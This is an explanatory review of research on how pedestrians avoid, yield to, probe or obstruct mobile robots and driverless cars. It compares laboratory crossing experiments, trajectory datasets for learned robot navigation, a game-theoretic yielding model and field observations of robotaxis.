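# How people behave around robots compared with how they behave around other people

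## Walking norms and robots that learn them

Mobile robots share pavements, university campuses, shopping malls and hospitals with pedestrians. Researchers in robotics, psychology and movement science study how people behave around these robots, partly because a robot moving through a crowd has to predict what the people in front of it will do next. Engineers often base these predictions on recordings of people walking among other people.

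Whether robots can learn walking norms safely depends on whether people respond to a robot as they would to a person in the same place, and on whether those responses change with the robot's own behavior. People might treat all robots differently from people, however the robots move, or they might treat a robot much like a person if it follows the same walking norms. Early evidence hints at the second possibility. In one experiment, walkers mostly gave way to a robot that never adjusted its course. In a later one, reported in *How do walkers behave when crossing the way of a mobile robot*, the robot followed human avoidance rules, and people behaved much as they do with each other.

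### How two walkers avoid each other

People who cross a busy square rarely collide, but few could state the rules they follow. In *Collision avoidance between two walkers*, Olivier, Marin and colleagues (2013) set out to measure those rules. They asked 30 volunteers, in groups of six, to walk from one corner of a 15-metre square to the opposite corner, and timed the start signals so that two people would reach the middle at about the same moment. Walls hid the walkers from each other until both had settled into a comfortable pace, about six metres from the centre. The researchers gave no instructions about speed or path.

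The study is based on the minimal predicted distance, which is how close two walkers will come if neither changes course or speed. If r is the position of one walker relative to the other and v is their relative velocity, the closest approach comes after t = −(r · v)/|v|² seconds, and the minimal predicted distance is the length of r + vt. Suppose two people walk at 1.5 metres per second on paths at right angles, one of them 6 metres from the crossing point and the other 6.5. The formula gives about 35 centimetres between the centres of their bodies, so they would collide. *Minimal predicted distance*, an earlier paper by the same group, found that walkers adjust only when this distance is below about one metre.

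In 260 of the 420 usable crossings, the predicted passing distance was below one metre, and both walkers acted to increase it. They raised it from 0.38 to 0.86 metres on average between roughly 3 and 1.6 seconds before the crossing. Olivier and colleagues calculated how much each small change of speed or heading altered the predicted distance, then added up the effects for each person. The walker who passed second contributed 56.8 per cent of the gain, and the one who passed first contributed 43.2 per cent. The second walker mainly slowed down at the start and turned aside later, while the first relied more on changes of heading than of speed throughout.

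Whoever had a slight lead when the two walkers came into view almost always passed the crossing point first. Another experiment with pairs of walkers, *Influence of person- and situation-specific characteristics on collision avoidance behavior* (2016), found that speed and heading alone predict this crossing order with 95 per cent confidence 2.5 metres before the crossing. The paper places that point before any avoidance begins, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier timing. At their walking pace, Olivier's volunteers would have been about 1.6 seconds from the crossing at that distance, and by then they had nearly finished adjusting. In both studies, though, the roles were settled early.

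In the 2016 experiment, gender, height and personality did not correlate with how people avoided each other, which suggests that avoidance depended on the situation rather than the person. If that is right, there is good reason to expect people to avoid a robot in the same way, because it too has a speed and a heading. However, *Human Height Is Positively Related to Interpersonal Dominance in Dyadic Interactions* reports an effect of height among 1,018 pedestrians who met the researchers' confederates in a busy shopping street. It estimates that 54 per cent would step aside for the shortest man (170 cm) and 84 per cent for the tallest (200 cm). Height explained only 7 per cent of the variation for male confederates and less for female ones, but a knee-high wheeled robot differs from a person by much more than 30 centimetres of height.

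A passive robot keeps its course and speed whatever the person does, so the person has to do all the avoiding. People sometimes face the same situation with each other. In *Adjustments of Speed and Path when Avoiding Collisions with Another Pedestrian*, Huber, Su and colleagues (2014) had walkers cross the path of a person who did not react, at various angles and speeds. This unresponsive pedestrian is the fair comparison for a passive robot. If researchers compare the robot with an ordinary pedestrian who helps avoid the collision, they cannot tell whether people are reacting to the machine or to its lack of response.

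These rules rest on narrow evidence. Olivier's volunteers were 26 years old on average and met one at a time in an empty hall. *Collision avoidance strategies in older adults* treats it as an open question whether older people follow the same strategies. Crowds add a further difficulty. In *Collision Avoidance With Multiple Walkers*, Meerhoff, Pettré and colleagues (2018) sent one person across the path of two others. In some formations the walkers avoided each other one pair at a time, while in others all three worked out jointly, as they walked, how to avoid colliding.

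### How a robot learns from recordings

In learned navigation, a robot moves using rules or predictions that engineers fit to recorded data instead of writing by hand.

A camera above a street or square usually records the pedestrians. People or software mark each pedestrian's position several times a second, and the sequence of positions is that person's trajectory. The two standard collections of trajectories, ETH and UCY, are small. *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (2019), a survey, lists 25 minutes of film and 650 trajectories for ETH, and 16.5 minutes and just over 700 trajectories for UCY.

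Engineers then fit a model that predicts how people will walk. In the usual task, as *Multi-modal Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes it, the model receives eight positions covering 3.2 seconds of a person's walk and predicts the next twelve, covering 4.8 seconds. Engineers adjust the model until its predictions are close to the paths people took, then test it on a scene they held back. The common score is the average displacement error, the mean distance between predicted and actual positions. In that paper's comparison, a simple linear predictor had an average error of 0.79 metres across the five scenes, and the best learned model had an average error of 0.57 metres.

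A robot that predicts where people will walk also needs a planner. The robot senses where people are, the predictor forecasts where they will go, and the planner picks a course that keeps clear of them. This cycle repeats many times a minute. Other systems skip the explicit forecast and learn a policy, a rule that leads straight from what the robot senses to its next movement. *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways to obtain one. In imitation learning, the policy copies demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, engineers first infer from demonstrations what walkers seem to be trading off, such as speed against distance from others, and the robot then plans by the same trade-off. Reinforcement learning proceeds by trial and error towards a reward, often in simulation, where the simulated people also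 need rules for how to move. In CrowdNav, a widely used training set-up, they follow ORCA, a formula under which each agent takes on a share of the avoidance.

No robot appears in the pedestrian datasets ETH and UCY because neither was collected to study robots. Pellegrini, Ess and colleagues made ETH for *You'll Never Walk Alone* (2009) to track several people at once in video. Lerner, Chrysanthou and Lischinski filmed the crowds in UCY for *Crowds by example* (2007) so that simulated characters could copy their paths. Robot builders later adopted both datasets, and by 2020 most work on predicting human paths reported results on them (*OpenTraj*, 2020).

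Researchers have found ways to work around the lack of robots in recorded footage of pedestrians. *Interaction-Merged Motion Planning* (2025) treats each recorded person in turn as the robot. A safety study from October 2026, *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, adds stationary robots to old footage as discs of 30 centimetres radius and checks whether each would have stopped in time. The study claims no more than that, and the filmed pedestrians cannot see the discs and will walk straight through them. The first method has a subtler flaw, because everyone around the stand-in robot was responding to a human.

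Newer datasets do include a robot. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (2026) lists JRDB, SiT, THÖR, SCAND and CrowdBot, recorded on campuses, in city streets and indoors. But Agrawal, Ostermann-Myrau and colleagues (2025), in *PeRoI*, object that JRDB, SiT and SCAND don't label how people responded to the robot. They add that prediction models typically either leave robots out or assume that everyone avoids them. The older, hand-written social force model treats walking as the sum of a pull towards a goal and pushes away from people and obstacles. If a robot is added as just another source of push, this model also assumes that everyone avoids it.

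There is a reasonable case for training social robots on human data. *A Survey on Human-aware Robot Navigation* (2021) argues that demonstrations from real pedestrians suit these robots because people respond intuitively to human-like behaviour. But a human-like path may not be enough to make a wheeled robot seem human-like, since much of what pedestrians communicate to each other isn't in their paths. Observers of delivery robots in *Robots Among Us* noted that eye contact and body language don't work with them, and that people are left unsure where the robots will go.

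If people do respond differently to robots, the robot faces a distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations or responses in a model's training data and those it meets in use. A predictor fitted to a dry street in summer may do badly on ice, when everyone shuffles. With a robot, the street and the people may be the same as in the training footage, and only the thing people are walking towards has changed. For example, a robot might arrive at a crossing slightly behind a pedestrian. Its model, fitted to pairs of humans, predicts that the pedestrian will carry on, so the robot slows. The pedestrian, wary of the machine, stops to let it by. Both end up standing still, each waiting for the other, although neither response would have caused trouble alone. Statisticians distinguish several kinds of shift, according to whether the situations or the responses to them change.

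### From yielding to abuse

Agrawal and colleagues sort responses to a robot into avoidance, neutrality and attraction. These categories cover most passers-by, but not people who help or hinder the robot.

Yielding means slowing, stopping or turning aside to let the other pass first. *Sharing the Sidewalk* (Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in Delft in which researchers deliberately steered a delivery robot without regard for pedestrians, who had to move out of its way. Ignoring the robot is just as common, and in a similar trial in Utrecht many people walked past without any visible reaction. Some people approach the robot, like the pedestrian in the *PeRoI* recordings who left the direct path, went up to it and then resumed walking. Others help, as in Estonia, where passers-by dug out delivery robots trapped in heavy snow.

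Probing a robot means acting on it to find out how it responds, as when a teenager steps in front of it to see whether it will brake. Obstruction means deliberately keeping the robot from moving on, for example if the teenager stays in front of it and moves left when it turns left. Robot abuse means persistent offensive action or physical violence, such as repeated kicks.

Some reactions to a robot look alike from above. A man who halts a metre in front of a delivery robot may be yielding, reading the label on its lid or blocking it, and for the first few seconds his trajectory is the same in each case. These reactions differ in intention, and navigation research has mostly studied friendly intentions. Singamaneni and colleagues distinguish expected intentions, such as crossing a street, from unexpected ones, such as trying to hinder the robot's every movement. Every paper on detecting intentions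 in their survey dealt with expected ones.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Experiments can isolate what causes people to change how they walk. Researchers can have the same person walk the same path, once meeting another person and once meeting a robot, or they can change only the robot's speed. But volunteers know they are being watched, and researchers sometimes tell them how to behave. In *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026), ten young men met a robot head-on in a corridor 3.2 metres wide, after being told to react to it as if it were a bicycle on a sidewalk. That is reasonable for testing how the robot steers, but it is very weak evidence of how people treat robots when left to themselves.

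Field studies record the ordinary behavior of people who never volunteered, but researchers have less control over the conditions, and the setting may be less ordinary than it looks. Weinberg and colleagues followed a six-month pilot of delivery robots in Pittsburgh in which residents placed only nine orders, and the operator simulated another 1,400 to create more encounters. Many routes ran along wide or quiet sidewalks, and the robots were not sent out during heavy rain and snow. Most passers-by were probably also new to the robots, so some of the behavior observed may be a novelty effect, a response to something unfamiliar that fades with exposure.

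Incident reports and online videos show what can happen, including events too rare or too unpleasant for an experiment, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens. *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* used footage that members of the public had chosen to post, and few people post videos of a robot passing by unnoticed. A clip of somebody kicking a robot shows that people do this, but calculating a rate would also require the number of encounters in which nobody did.

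## Why people might treat a robot differently

Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2017), in *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?*, report that volunteers often gave way to a passive robot even when they were on course to pass first. Giving way was harder, because it required much larger changes of path or speed than keeping the lead. The volunteers judged the risk of collision accurately, so they had not misread the situation. The researchers thought that passing in front of the robot felt dangerous, and they suggested three possible reasons but did not test them. Some other explanations predict that people will be less considerate towards robots than towards each other.

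### Rival explanations

One of the three possible reasons is fear of injury. The robot weighed 25 kilograms, looked metallic and compact, and could have hurt someone's legs in a collision. If this is why people gave way, they would probably keep clear of heavy or fast machines more than light or slow ones, and also keep clear of a person pushing a loaded trolley. Practice around the machine would probably make little difference as long as it could still hurt them.

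The volunteers also didn't know what controlled the robot or where it was going. People who can't tell what a robot will do should hesitate, look around for clues and give way most when its movements are erratic. They should become more confident once its course makes its destination obvious, even if it is just as heavy.

A third suggestion is that people lack practice with robots. People avoid colliding with each other every day and expect the other person to help, but few have had to avoid a robot. If so, their behaviour should change as they meet more robots. They will probably grow bolder if the robots usually stop for them, and stay out of the way if the robots keep going.

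A robot's novelty can draw people towards it, though this effect fades with exposure. People may stop to film the robot or step in front of it to see what it does.

Another explanation is that being rude to a robot has no social consequences. A person who pushes in front of another pedestrian risks a glare or an angry remark, but a robot can't take offence. If so, people will be less courteous to robots, and may become even less so as they discover that nobody objects. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a study of delivery robots in city streets, describes pedestrians casually opening the food compartments of robots waiting outside restaurants for orders. Few of them would have opened a courier's bag, though curiosity could also explain why they opened the compartments.

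In *The Media Equation* (1996), by contrast, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people automatically apply social rules to computers and other media, even though they know that machines have no feelings. In one of their experiments, people rated a computer's performance more kindly when they entered the ratings on that computer than on another one. If the same holds for walking, pushing in front of a robot should feel at least a little rude. People should also treat a robot much like a person who moves in the same way, so they would treat a robot that never gives way like an inconsiderate pedestrian.

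### A yielding game

Most of these explanations can be expressed in one simple calculation. Suppose a person and a robot reach a narrow crossing point at the same moment. The person can wait and lose 3 seconds, or go first. Going first loses no time if the robot yields. If it doesn't, they collide, which the person considers as bad as losing 300 seconds.

Let p be the chance that the robot fails to yield. The expected loss from going first is 300p seconds, so the person should go only if 300p is less than 3, which means p must be below 1 per cent. Someone who believes p is 5 per cent expects to lose 15 seconds and waits. If the same person believes p is 0.1 per cent, they expect to lose 0.3 seconds and go. Different estimates of p can therefore explain why people defer to an unfamiliar robot but walk out in front of one they know will stop, even if their feelings about robots stay the same.

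Fear of injury affects behaviour by making contact seem worse. If a bump from a small, light robot is only as bad as losing 30 seconds, the threshold rises to 10 per cent, and a person who believes the robot fails to yield 5 per cent of the time will go first. Unreadable intentions and lack of practice affect p, the chance that the robot fails to yield, or the person's estimate of it.

Pushing in front of another person is embarrassing, whether or not they yield. If the embarrassment is as bad as a 2-second delay, the person goes only when 300p + 2 is less than 3, and the threshold falls to about 0.3 per cent. If it is worse than a 3-second delay, the person waits even for somebody who is certain to yield. This embarrassment may stop bold people from always taking advantage of timid ones. People may not feel it with a robot, and if robots are new to them, curiosity can even give them a reason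 to go first, to find out whether the robot will stop.

Personal experience is a slow way to reach such low estimates. A person would need about 300 encounters without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the chance of failure is below 1 per cent. Anyone who, after a few encounters, treats robots as certain to stop must be relying on something else, such as the maker's reputation, videos or the sight of other people stepping out safely.

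### Crosswalk chicken

Adam Millard-Ball, a researcher at the University of California, Santa Cruz, applied this kind of reasoning to driverless cars. His paper *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) treats a crossing as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. He set out the argument for planners in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016).

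Millard-Ball argues that on most streets today, pedestrians yield to cars even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose from a collision and the risk that the driver is drunk or distracted is too high. A driverless car will be neither, and it will follow the law, so pedestrians can "cross with impunity" if the car has enough distance to brake. He observes that a good way to win at chicken is to behave like a sociopath who would rather die than swerve, which a driverless car can't do. Pedestrians also gain an incentive to be unpredictable, because stepping into the street may be enough to make a cautious car slow down.

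He expects this to make driverless cars slow in dense city centres and to shift some trips to walking and cycling. He imagines gridlock in Manhattan in 2050 and children playing basketball on residential streets. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in Maclean's, adds a commercial reason to expect caution. Volvo and Google had said they would accept liability for collisions, which would push them to design cars that avoid any contact with pedestrians.

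Legal penalties could deter people from stepping into the road. Millard-Ball mentions stricter enforcement against jaywalking, along with fences between pavement and road, as ways to keep traffic moving. A fine can be effective even if police rarely impose it. If being fined is as bad as losing an hour, and police catch one offender in a thousand, the risk is equivalent to losing 3.6 seconds each time someone steps out, more than the 3 seconds saved. But a fine for jaywalking can't deter people at a marked crossing, where they have the right to go first.

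Pedestrians may also trust autonomous cars less than the argument requires. As The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes, Millard-Ball's paper assumes that pedestrians can tell which cars are autonomous. While autonomous and human-driven cars share the road, people who are unsure which kind is approaching may wait. A car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour also needs almost 9 metres to stop under hard braking (7 metres per second squared), so someone who steps out 5 metres ahead is in danger however well the software works.

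Habit is the hardest objection to answer with game theory. Most adults have waited for cars since childhood and probably don't recalculate the risk at every kerb, so they could go on waiting for years after it stopped being worthwhile. Millard-Ball had a model but no field test of his own. In UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, he said that he wanted to step in front of a driverless car but always noticed them a bit too late.

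### What pedestrians do around driverless cars

The earliest field evidence comes from cars that only appeared to be driverless. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid a driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat. They fitted an electric Volkswagen with dummy sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car", then drove it up to people at a crosswalk and a traffic circle on the Stanford campus. They filmed 67 encounters, 49 at the crosswalk and 18 at the circle, and interviewed 30 of the people, 26 of whom believed the car was driving itself.

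Only two of the 67 pedestrians clearly walked around the car to avoid its front. Both did so on the second day, when the driver approached faster, stopped later and sometimes started forward again just as the pedestrian was about to cross. Other people hesitated or looked for a driver in the front seat. This fits the idea that people become cautious when they can't read intentions, but two people are very little evidence. The one person who seemed upset told the researchers that a human driver would have provoked a really negative reaction, but that an autonomous car was an interesting concept. The car's novelty seems to have made this person more patient with it.

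Rothenbücher and colleagues concluded that people mostly kept to their usual habits with cars. They didn't compare these encounters with similar ones where the driver was visible, so this conclusion depends on their own judgement of the videos. The study also can't settle Millard-Ball's argument, because pedestrians at the crosswalk already had the right of way.

*On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a larger British study, has the same difficulty. The researchers drove a Nissan Leaf with a hidden driver around the University of Nottingham campus, past three zebra crossings and one unmarked crossing point. The car gave way to everyone who wanted to cross. The researchers coded the behaviour of 520 pedestrians on video and collected 64 survey responses. Of the 43 respondents who had been waiting to cross, 37 trusted the car to stop and 37 crossed in front of it. The other six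 went behind it, took another route or changed their minds. But only 33 of the 64 respondents were sure the car was driving itself, so some may have been trusting an ordinary driver.

The car also had experimental displays, including a face that smiled when the car gave way. Twenty-five of those 43 people did not notice any display before crossing, and most respondents relied on the car's speed, distance or position. One person had seen the car earlier and was curious whether it would stop, which is a mild case of probing. Large and colleagues also cite field studies in which pedestrians behaved aggressively towards such cars or played with them to test their sensors.

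Recordings of real self-driving test cars suggest that pedestrians are more cautious around them than around human-driven cars. In *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) extracted near-misses from Argoverse 2, a collection of traffic recordings from six American cities. They counted an encounter as a near-miss if, for at least a second, the projected paths of the car and pedestrian would have led to a collision within five seconds. They found 411 such encounters with the self-driving car and 2,404 with human-driven ones, then trained a separate model to imitate the pedestrians in each group.

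The results suggest that pedestrians reacted sooner to the self-driving car, crossed more slowly in front of it and yielded to it more often. That is the opposite of what Millard-Ball predicts. But the yielding rates come from encounters that the models generated, so they are only as reliable as the models. The self-driving car may also have braked or turned differently from human drivers, and nobody knows how many pedestrians recognised it by the sensors on its roof. Al-Haideri and Farooq's *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset*, which uses another 2026 model, suggests that people near autonomous vehicles respond both to risk and to the wish to keep moving, though the model predicted their movements only moderately well.

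Drivers seem more willing than pedestrians to take advantage of driverless cars. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) compared 706 cases of drivers cutting in front of a Waymo robotaxi with 3,172 cases of drivers cutting in front of a human-driven car. The median gap was 7.58 metres for the Waymos and 9.57 metres for the human-driven cars. A difference remained when they compared cars at similar speeds. Drivers may have been exploiting the Waymos' caution, or they may have judged correctly that a Waymo would brake smoothly and that a shorter gap was safe enough.

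Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may also cut in front of the Waymo because it leaves more space behind the car ahead. The drivers who cut in were faster than the Waymo by a median of 6.9 kilometres an hour, compared with 3.8 for those who cut in front of human-driven vehicles. This extra speed makes a short gap less risky because the gap is already growing. Gaps under 5 metres were also rarer in front of the Waymo, at 9.1 per cent compared with 14.4 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with drivers recklessly exploiting it.

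Robotaxis don't always yield to pedestrians. Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* journalist, recorded more than a dozen Waymos in a week driving past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk in San Francisco (Ionescu, *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, 2024). Waymo said that its cars judge whether a person seems about to cross, and may not stop if the cars beside them don't (Slashdot, *Should Waymo robotaxis always stop for pedestrians in crosswalks*). In January 2026, a Waymo struck a nine-year-old who was crossing midblock near a school in Santa Monica, according to a preliminary account by the NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

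Still, failing to yield is far more common than hitting someone. Waymo estimates that its cars have 92 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed crash reports and found them consistent with that estimate. The yielding game treats failing to yield and hitting someone as the same event, but Fowler could put a foot on the crossing, watch the car and stop when it kept coming. A pedestrian who can retreat may test a car at little risk, even if it often fails to yield.

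People who deliberately block robotaxis rely on the cars not moving towards anyone standing close to them. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026), citing *The New York Times*, describes a man who trapped three passengers in San Francisco that January. He punched the windows for six minutes and screamed at them for "giving money to a robot". Waymo's support staff told them to stay inside, and the car drove off once he had moved far enough away. In Los Angeles, five people on e-bikes surrounded another Waymo and tried to open its doors.

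These anecdotes don't show how often pedestrians block robotaxis or step out in front of them to save time. They also include behavior that Millard-Ball's game doesn't cover, because his pedestrians take priority in order to cross the road. A man who spends six minutes in front of a car isn't in a hurry to cross, and his reasons are more like those of other adults who attack robots.

### How far roads resemble pavements

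Some objections to Millard-Ball's argument are weaker for delivery robots on a pavement. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second can stop in just over half a metre, even if it brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared, so it nearly always has room. Nobody will mistake it for a human-driven vehicle, and jaywalking laws don't apply. Pedestrians also have no lifelong habit of waiting for robots as they do for cars. If people learn that these robots always stop, they might take priority over them sooner than over driverless cars.

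People also have less to gain from going first. A pedestrian who waits for a car may lose several seconds, while stepping around a small robot might take half a second. If a bump is as bad as losing 30 seconds, the threshold for going first is about 1.7 per cent, close to the 1 per cent in the original game. People lose little by giving way to the robot, and *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of robots in places where people are on the move, notes that bystanders have repeatedly been observed clearing space for robots and adapting to their movements.

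Studies of driverless cars may understate how much it matters on a pavement that people can't read a robot's intentions. Drivers sit behind glass, and Rothenbücher and colleagues suggest that pedestrians coped with an apparently empty car because they already cross at night, when they can't see the driver. On a pavement, people are used to reading the faces and bodies of other walkers, so a robot takes away more of what they normally rely on.

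Finally, every version of the yielding game assumes that the person has noticed the robot. A car is hard to miss, but the delivery robots in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* were about knee-high to a man. The paper describes fast walkers in a crowded part of Seoul who looked straight ahead, often while on the phone, and rarely glanced down. The robots often came close to colliding with people who hadn't noticed them and so hadn't decided whether to yield.

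## Laboratory experiments on who passes first

In a laboratory, researchers can make sure that volunteers notice the robot every time and control who is ahead when it comes into view. Vassallo and colleagues did this in both their experiments, first with a passive robot and then with one that made room for the walker, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

### Who is ahead, and by how much

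The minimal predicted distance doesn't show whether the person or the robot will pass first, so Vassallo and colleagues gave it a sign for the 2017 experiment. The signed minimal predicted distance has the same size as before, the length of r + vt, but is positive if the person would reach the crossing point first and negative if the robot would.

Suppose the paths cross at right angles. The person is a metres from the crossing point and walks at speed u, while the robot is b metres from it and moves at speed w. The signed distance is then (ub − wa)/√(u² + w²).

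If a walker is 4 metres from the crossing point and a robot is 4.4 metres from it, both moving at 1.4 metres per second, the top of the fraction is 1.4 × 4.4 − 1.4 × 4 = 0.56 and the bottom is 1.98, which gives about +0.28 metres. After three seconds, the walker will be 20 centimetres past the crossing point and the robot 20 centimetres short of it, so their centres will be 28 centimetres apart on the diagonal, which is close enough for a collision. The walker reaches the crossing point first, but by less than 0.3 seconds.

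If the value moves away from zero during an encounter, someone is making more room. If it falls from positive to negative, the walker was on course to pass first but is now on course to pass second.

### A robot that never gave way

Seven volunteers, six of them men, took part in the 2017 experiment. Each crossed a gymnasium 40 times, passing through a gap between two-metre-high walls. The researchers told them only that a moving obstacle beyond the gap could interfere with them. The obstacle was a wheeled robot 1.42 metres tall, which drove straight across their path at 1.4 metres per second. Cameras measured each walker's speed before the gap, and the researchers used this to time the robot's start, aiming for it to reach the crossing point up to 0.6 seconds before or after the walker.

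The robot stood still by design in four of each person's crossings and failed to start in nine others, which left 243 trials. Walkers started ahead in 174 of these. They kept the lead in 104 and gave it up in 70, which is 40 per cent of the trials they started ahead in and 29 per cent of all trials. The robot started ahead in the other 69, and nobody took the lead from it. If walkers had simply misjudged who was ahead, they should sometimes have taken the lead from the robot as well.

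The leads that people gave up were mostly small. The median signed distance in those 70 trials was +0.29 metres at the start and −0.58 metres at the end. Vassallo and colleagues estimated that walkers went first if their lead was larger than about 0.8 metres. In other respects, the volunteers treated the robot much like a person. They hardly adjusted when already on course to pass more than a metre ahead, and they finished avoiding the robot well before they reached it.

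Walkers who gave up a lead changed the signed distance by a median of 0.90 metres, while those who kept a lead of less than about a metre changed it by only 0.07 metres. But this comparison exaggerates how much more adjustment giving way takes, because the walkers who stayed ahead had started with a median lead of 0.81 metres and needed to adjust little.

Someone who starts 0.28 metres ahead has to make an effort whether they pass first or second, but slowing down to pass second may well be easier. If the walker in the worked example changes only speed, they have to slow from 1.4 to about 1.04 metres per second to end up 0.58 metres behind, or speed up to about 1.75 metres per second to end up 0.94 metres ahead, the median for people who passed first.

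The timing didn't work out as planned either. At walking pace, a difference of up to 0.6 seconds in arrival time should have put walkers no more than about 0.6 metres ahead of or behind the robot, and ahead in roughly half the trials. They were ahead in 72 per cent, and when they stayed ahead, the largest fifth of their leads had a median of 1.37 metres. This affects the 40 per cent figure, because a person has no need to yield to a robot that will pass more than a metre behind them.

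### A robot that made room

The follow-up, *How do walkers behave when crossing the way of a mobile robot*, used the same model of robot and a similar gap between walls. Ten volunteers, eight men and two women, crossed 30 times each. The researchers told them that a robot might obstruct them and could adapt its path to theirs. They set the robot's speed so that the signed distance would vary randomly between −0.9 and +0.9 metres when the walker came through the gap.

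The robot changed course two metres before the crossing point. It aimed to pass behind the walker if the walker had been ahead at the gap, and in front if the walker had been behind. This simplifies what people do, because the robot made a single planned detour and chose its direction based on the situation at first sight.

If two walkers are due to arrive at exactly the same moment, both could take the same role and get in each other's way. Choosing early helps avoid this. The robot measured the signed distance when the walker appeared, never found it to be exactly zero, and committed to going first or second. The paper reports no such conflicts in any trial.

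Walkers were ahead at the start of 166 of the 279 usable trials. They kept the lead in 144 and gave it up in 22, which is 8 per cent of all trials and 13 per cent of those they started ahead. The tipping point had dropped to about 0.39 metres. Walkers who started with a lead of between 0.39 and 0.74 metres finished in front in 94 per cent of trials. The robot was ahead at the start of the other 113 trials, and walkers took the lead from it in three, which the paper sets aside as outliers.

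Nine of the ten volunteers gave up a lead at least once. They also took longer to settle on a course when they did, adjusting until 69 per cent of the way through the encounter on average, compared with 55 per cent when they kept it.

The robot was programmed to pass behind the walker, so in those 22 trials both gave way. Neither got stuck, but they came closer together than in the other trials. The median closest distance was 0.71 metres, compared with 1.08 metres when the walker kept the lead and 1.14 metres when the robot did.

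The paper concludes that people behave towards such a robot much as they do towards another walker. But the pairs of people that Olivier and colleagues studied almost never changed their crossing order. Thirteen per cent is much closer to that than 40 per cent, but people may still be somewhat more cautious around a machine. The comparison is also indirect, because the human results come from earlier volunteers in a different hall, and nobody in either robot experiment crossed paths with a person under the same conditions.

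### Was it the way the robot moved?

*How do walkers behave when crossing the way of a mobile robot* acknowledges that the 2017 experiment couldn't separate the effect of the robot being passive from the effect of it being artificial. Adding a reactive robot helps separate them, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

Walkers started with different leads, but allowing for this makes the contrast larger. The published figures allow a rough comparison of trials where the lead was below about 0.7 metres. In 2017, walkers gave up the lead in about 70 such trials and kept it in about 10, yielding almost nine times in ten. In 2018, they gave it up in at most 22 and kept it in about 72, yielding less than a quarter of the time. The comparison is rough partly because the researchers measured the starting lead when the robot reached full speed in 2017, but when the walker came through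 the gap in 2018.

The small samples are a bigger concern, since a few timid or bold people could change the totals. The gap between 40 and 13 per cent is 27 percentage points. If every trial were independent, chance would typically produce a gap of about 5 points between groups of this size. But trials by the same person tend to be similar, and if the correlation between them was 0.3, which is fairly strong, the typical chance gap would be about 12 points. The difference would still be hard to attribute to chance, but the evidence is much weaker than 522 independent trials would provide.

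The reactive robot also affected the outcome directly by turning aside. In the worked example, a walker who hesitates for 0.3 seconds loses the lead to a passive robot. If the robot instead turns 10 degrees to pass behind the walker when it is 2 metres from the crossing point, the predicted distance rises from 0.28 to 0.50 metres even if the walker does nothing. The walker then has to hesitate for more than half a second to lose the lead. The same slightly nervous person could therefore give up the lead in one experiment and keep it in the other. This can't explain most of the 2017 cases, though, because those walkers typically ended up 0.58 metres behind, which takes more than a brief hesitation.

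The instructions may have mattered more. Unlike people who expect an obstacle, people who have heard that a robot can adapt to their path have a reason to go first before it has done anything, because they can expect it to make way for them. In terms of the yielding game, the instructions lowered the 2018 volunteers' estimate of the chance that the robot would fail to yield.

Some evidence suggests that instructions don't have a large effect. The 2018 paper cites an experiment in which people who met a robot head-on behaved similarly whether or not they had been told its path. That result may not apply to telling people that the robot will respond to them.

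Volunteers could also learn from experience. Those in the 2017 experiment met the moving robot up to 36 times and never saw it yield, while those in the 2018 experiment had up to 28 encounters with a robot that made room. Neither paper compares early trials with late ones, so it is unclear whether people responded to the robot's movement at first sight or learned over time what it would do. The difference matters because many people on a pavement will meet a particular robot only once.

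Walkers may have decided before they saw the robot turn. At walking pace, the robot was about 1.4 seconds from the crossing point when it began to turn. The pairs Olivier and colleagues studied had nearly finished adjusting 1.6 seconds before they passed each other. If the 2018 volunteers reacted that early, many decided before the robot visibly made room, and the instructions or earlier trials must have guided them. In another experiment, however, people walking at their normal speed began to brake only about 1.5 seconds before the closest approach, which would have left them time to respond to the turn.

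### A person who doesn't react

In the other experiment, by Huber and colleagues, ten participants walked 12 metres across a room while a 25-year-old man crossed their path at 45, 90 or 135 degrees. In other trials he stood still, came straight towards them or was absent. He had practised matching each participant's speed so that the two would meet in the middle. He did not react to the participants, and the researchers had told them in advance that he would not.

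The design included 450 crossings, with ten people each completing every combination of three crossing angles and three walking speeds five times. Participants passed in front of the man in only three crossings. When the paths crossed at right angles, they usually slowed down and turned aside to pass behind him. People therefore almost always give way to an unresponsive person if the two are due to reach the crossing point at the same time, so yielding in this way isn't specific to robots.

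Huber and colleagues also suggest that people leave extra space in front of a moving walker. This would make passing behind the easier choice in a tie, even if people don't consider whether the other person will help.

However, the man timed his walk to create a tie, so participants had no lead to give up. The experiment can't show whether they would have given up a lead of 0.3 or 0.6 metres to him, as people did to the passive robot.

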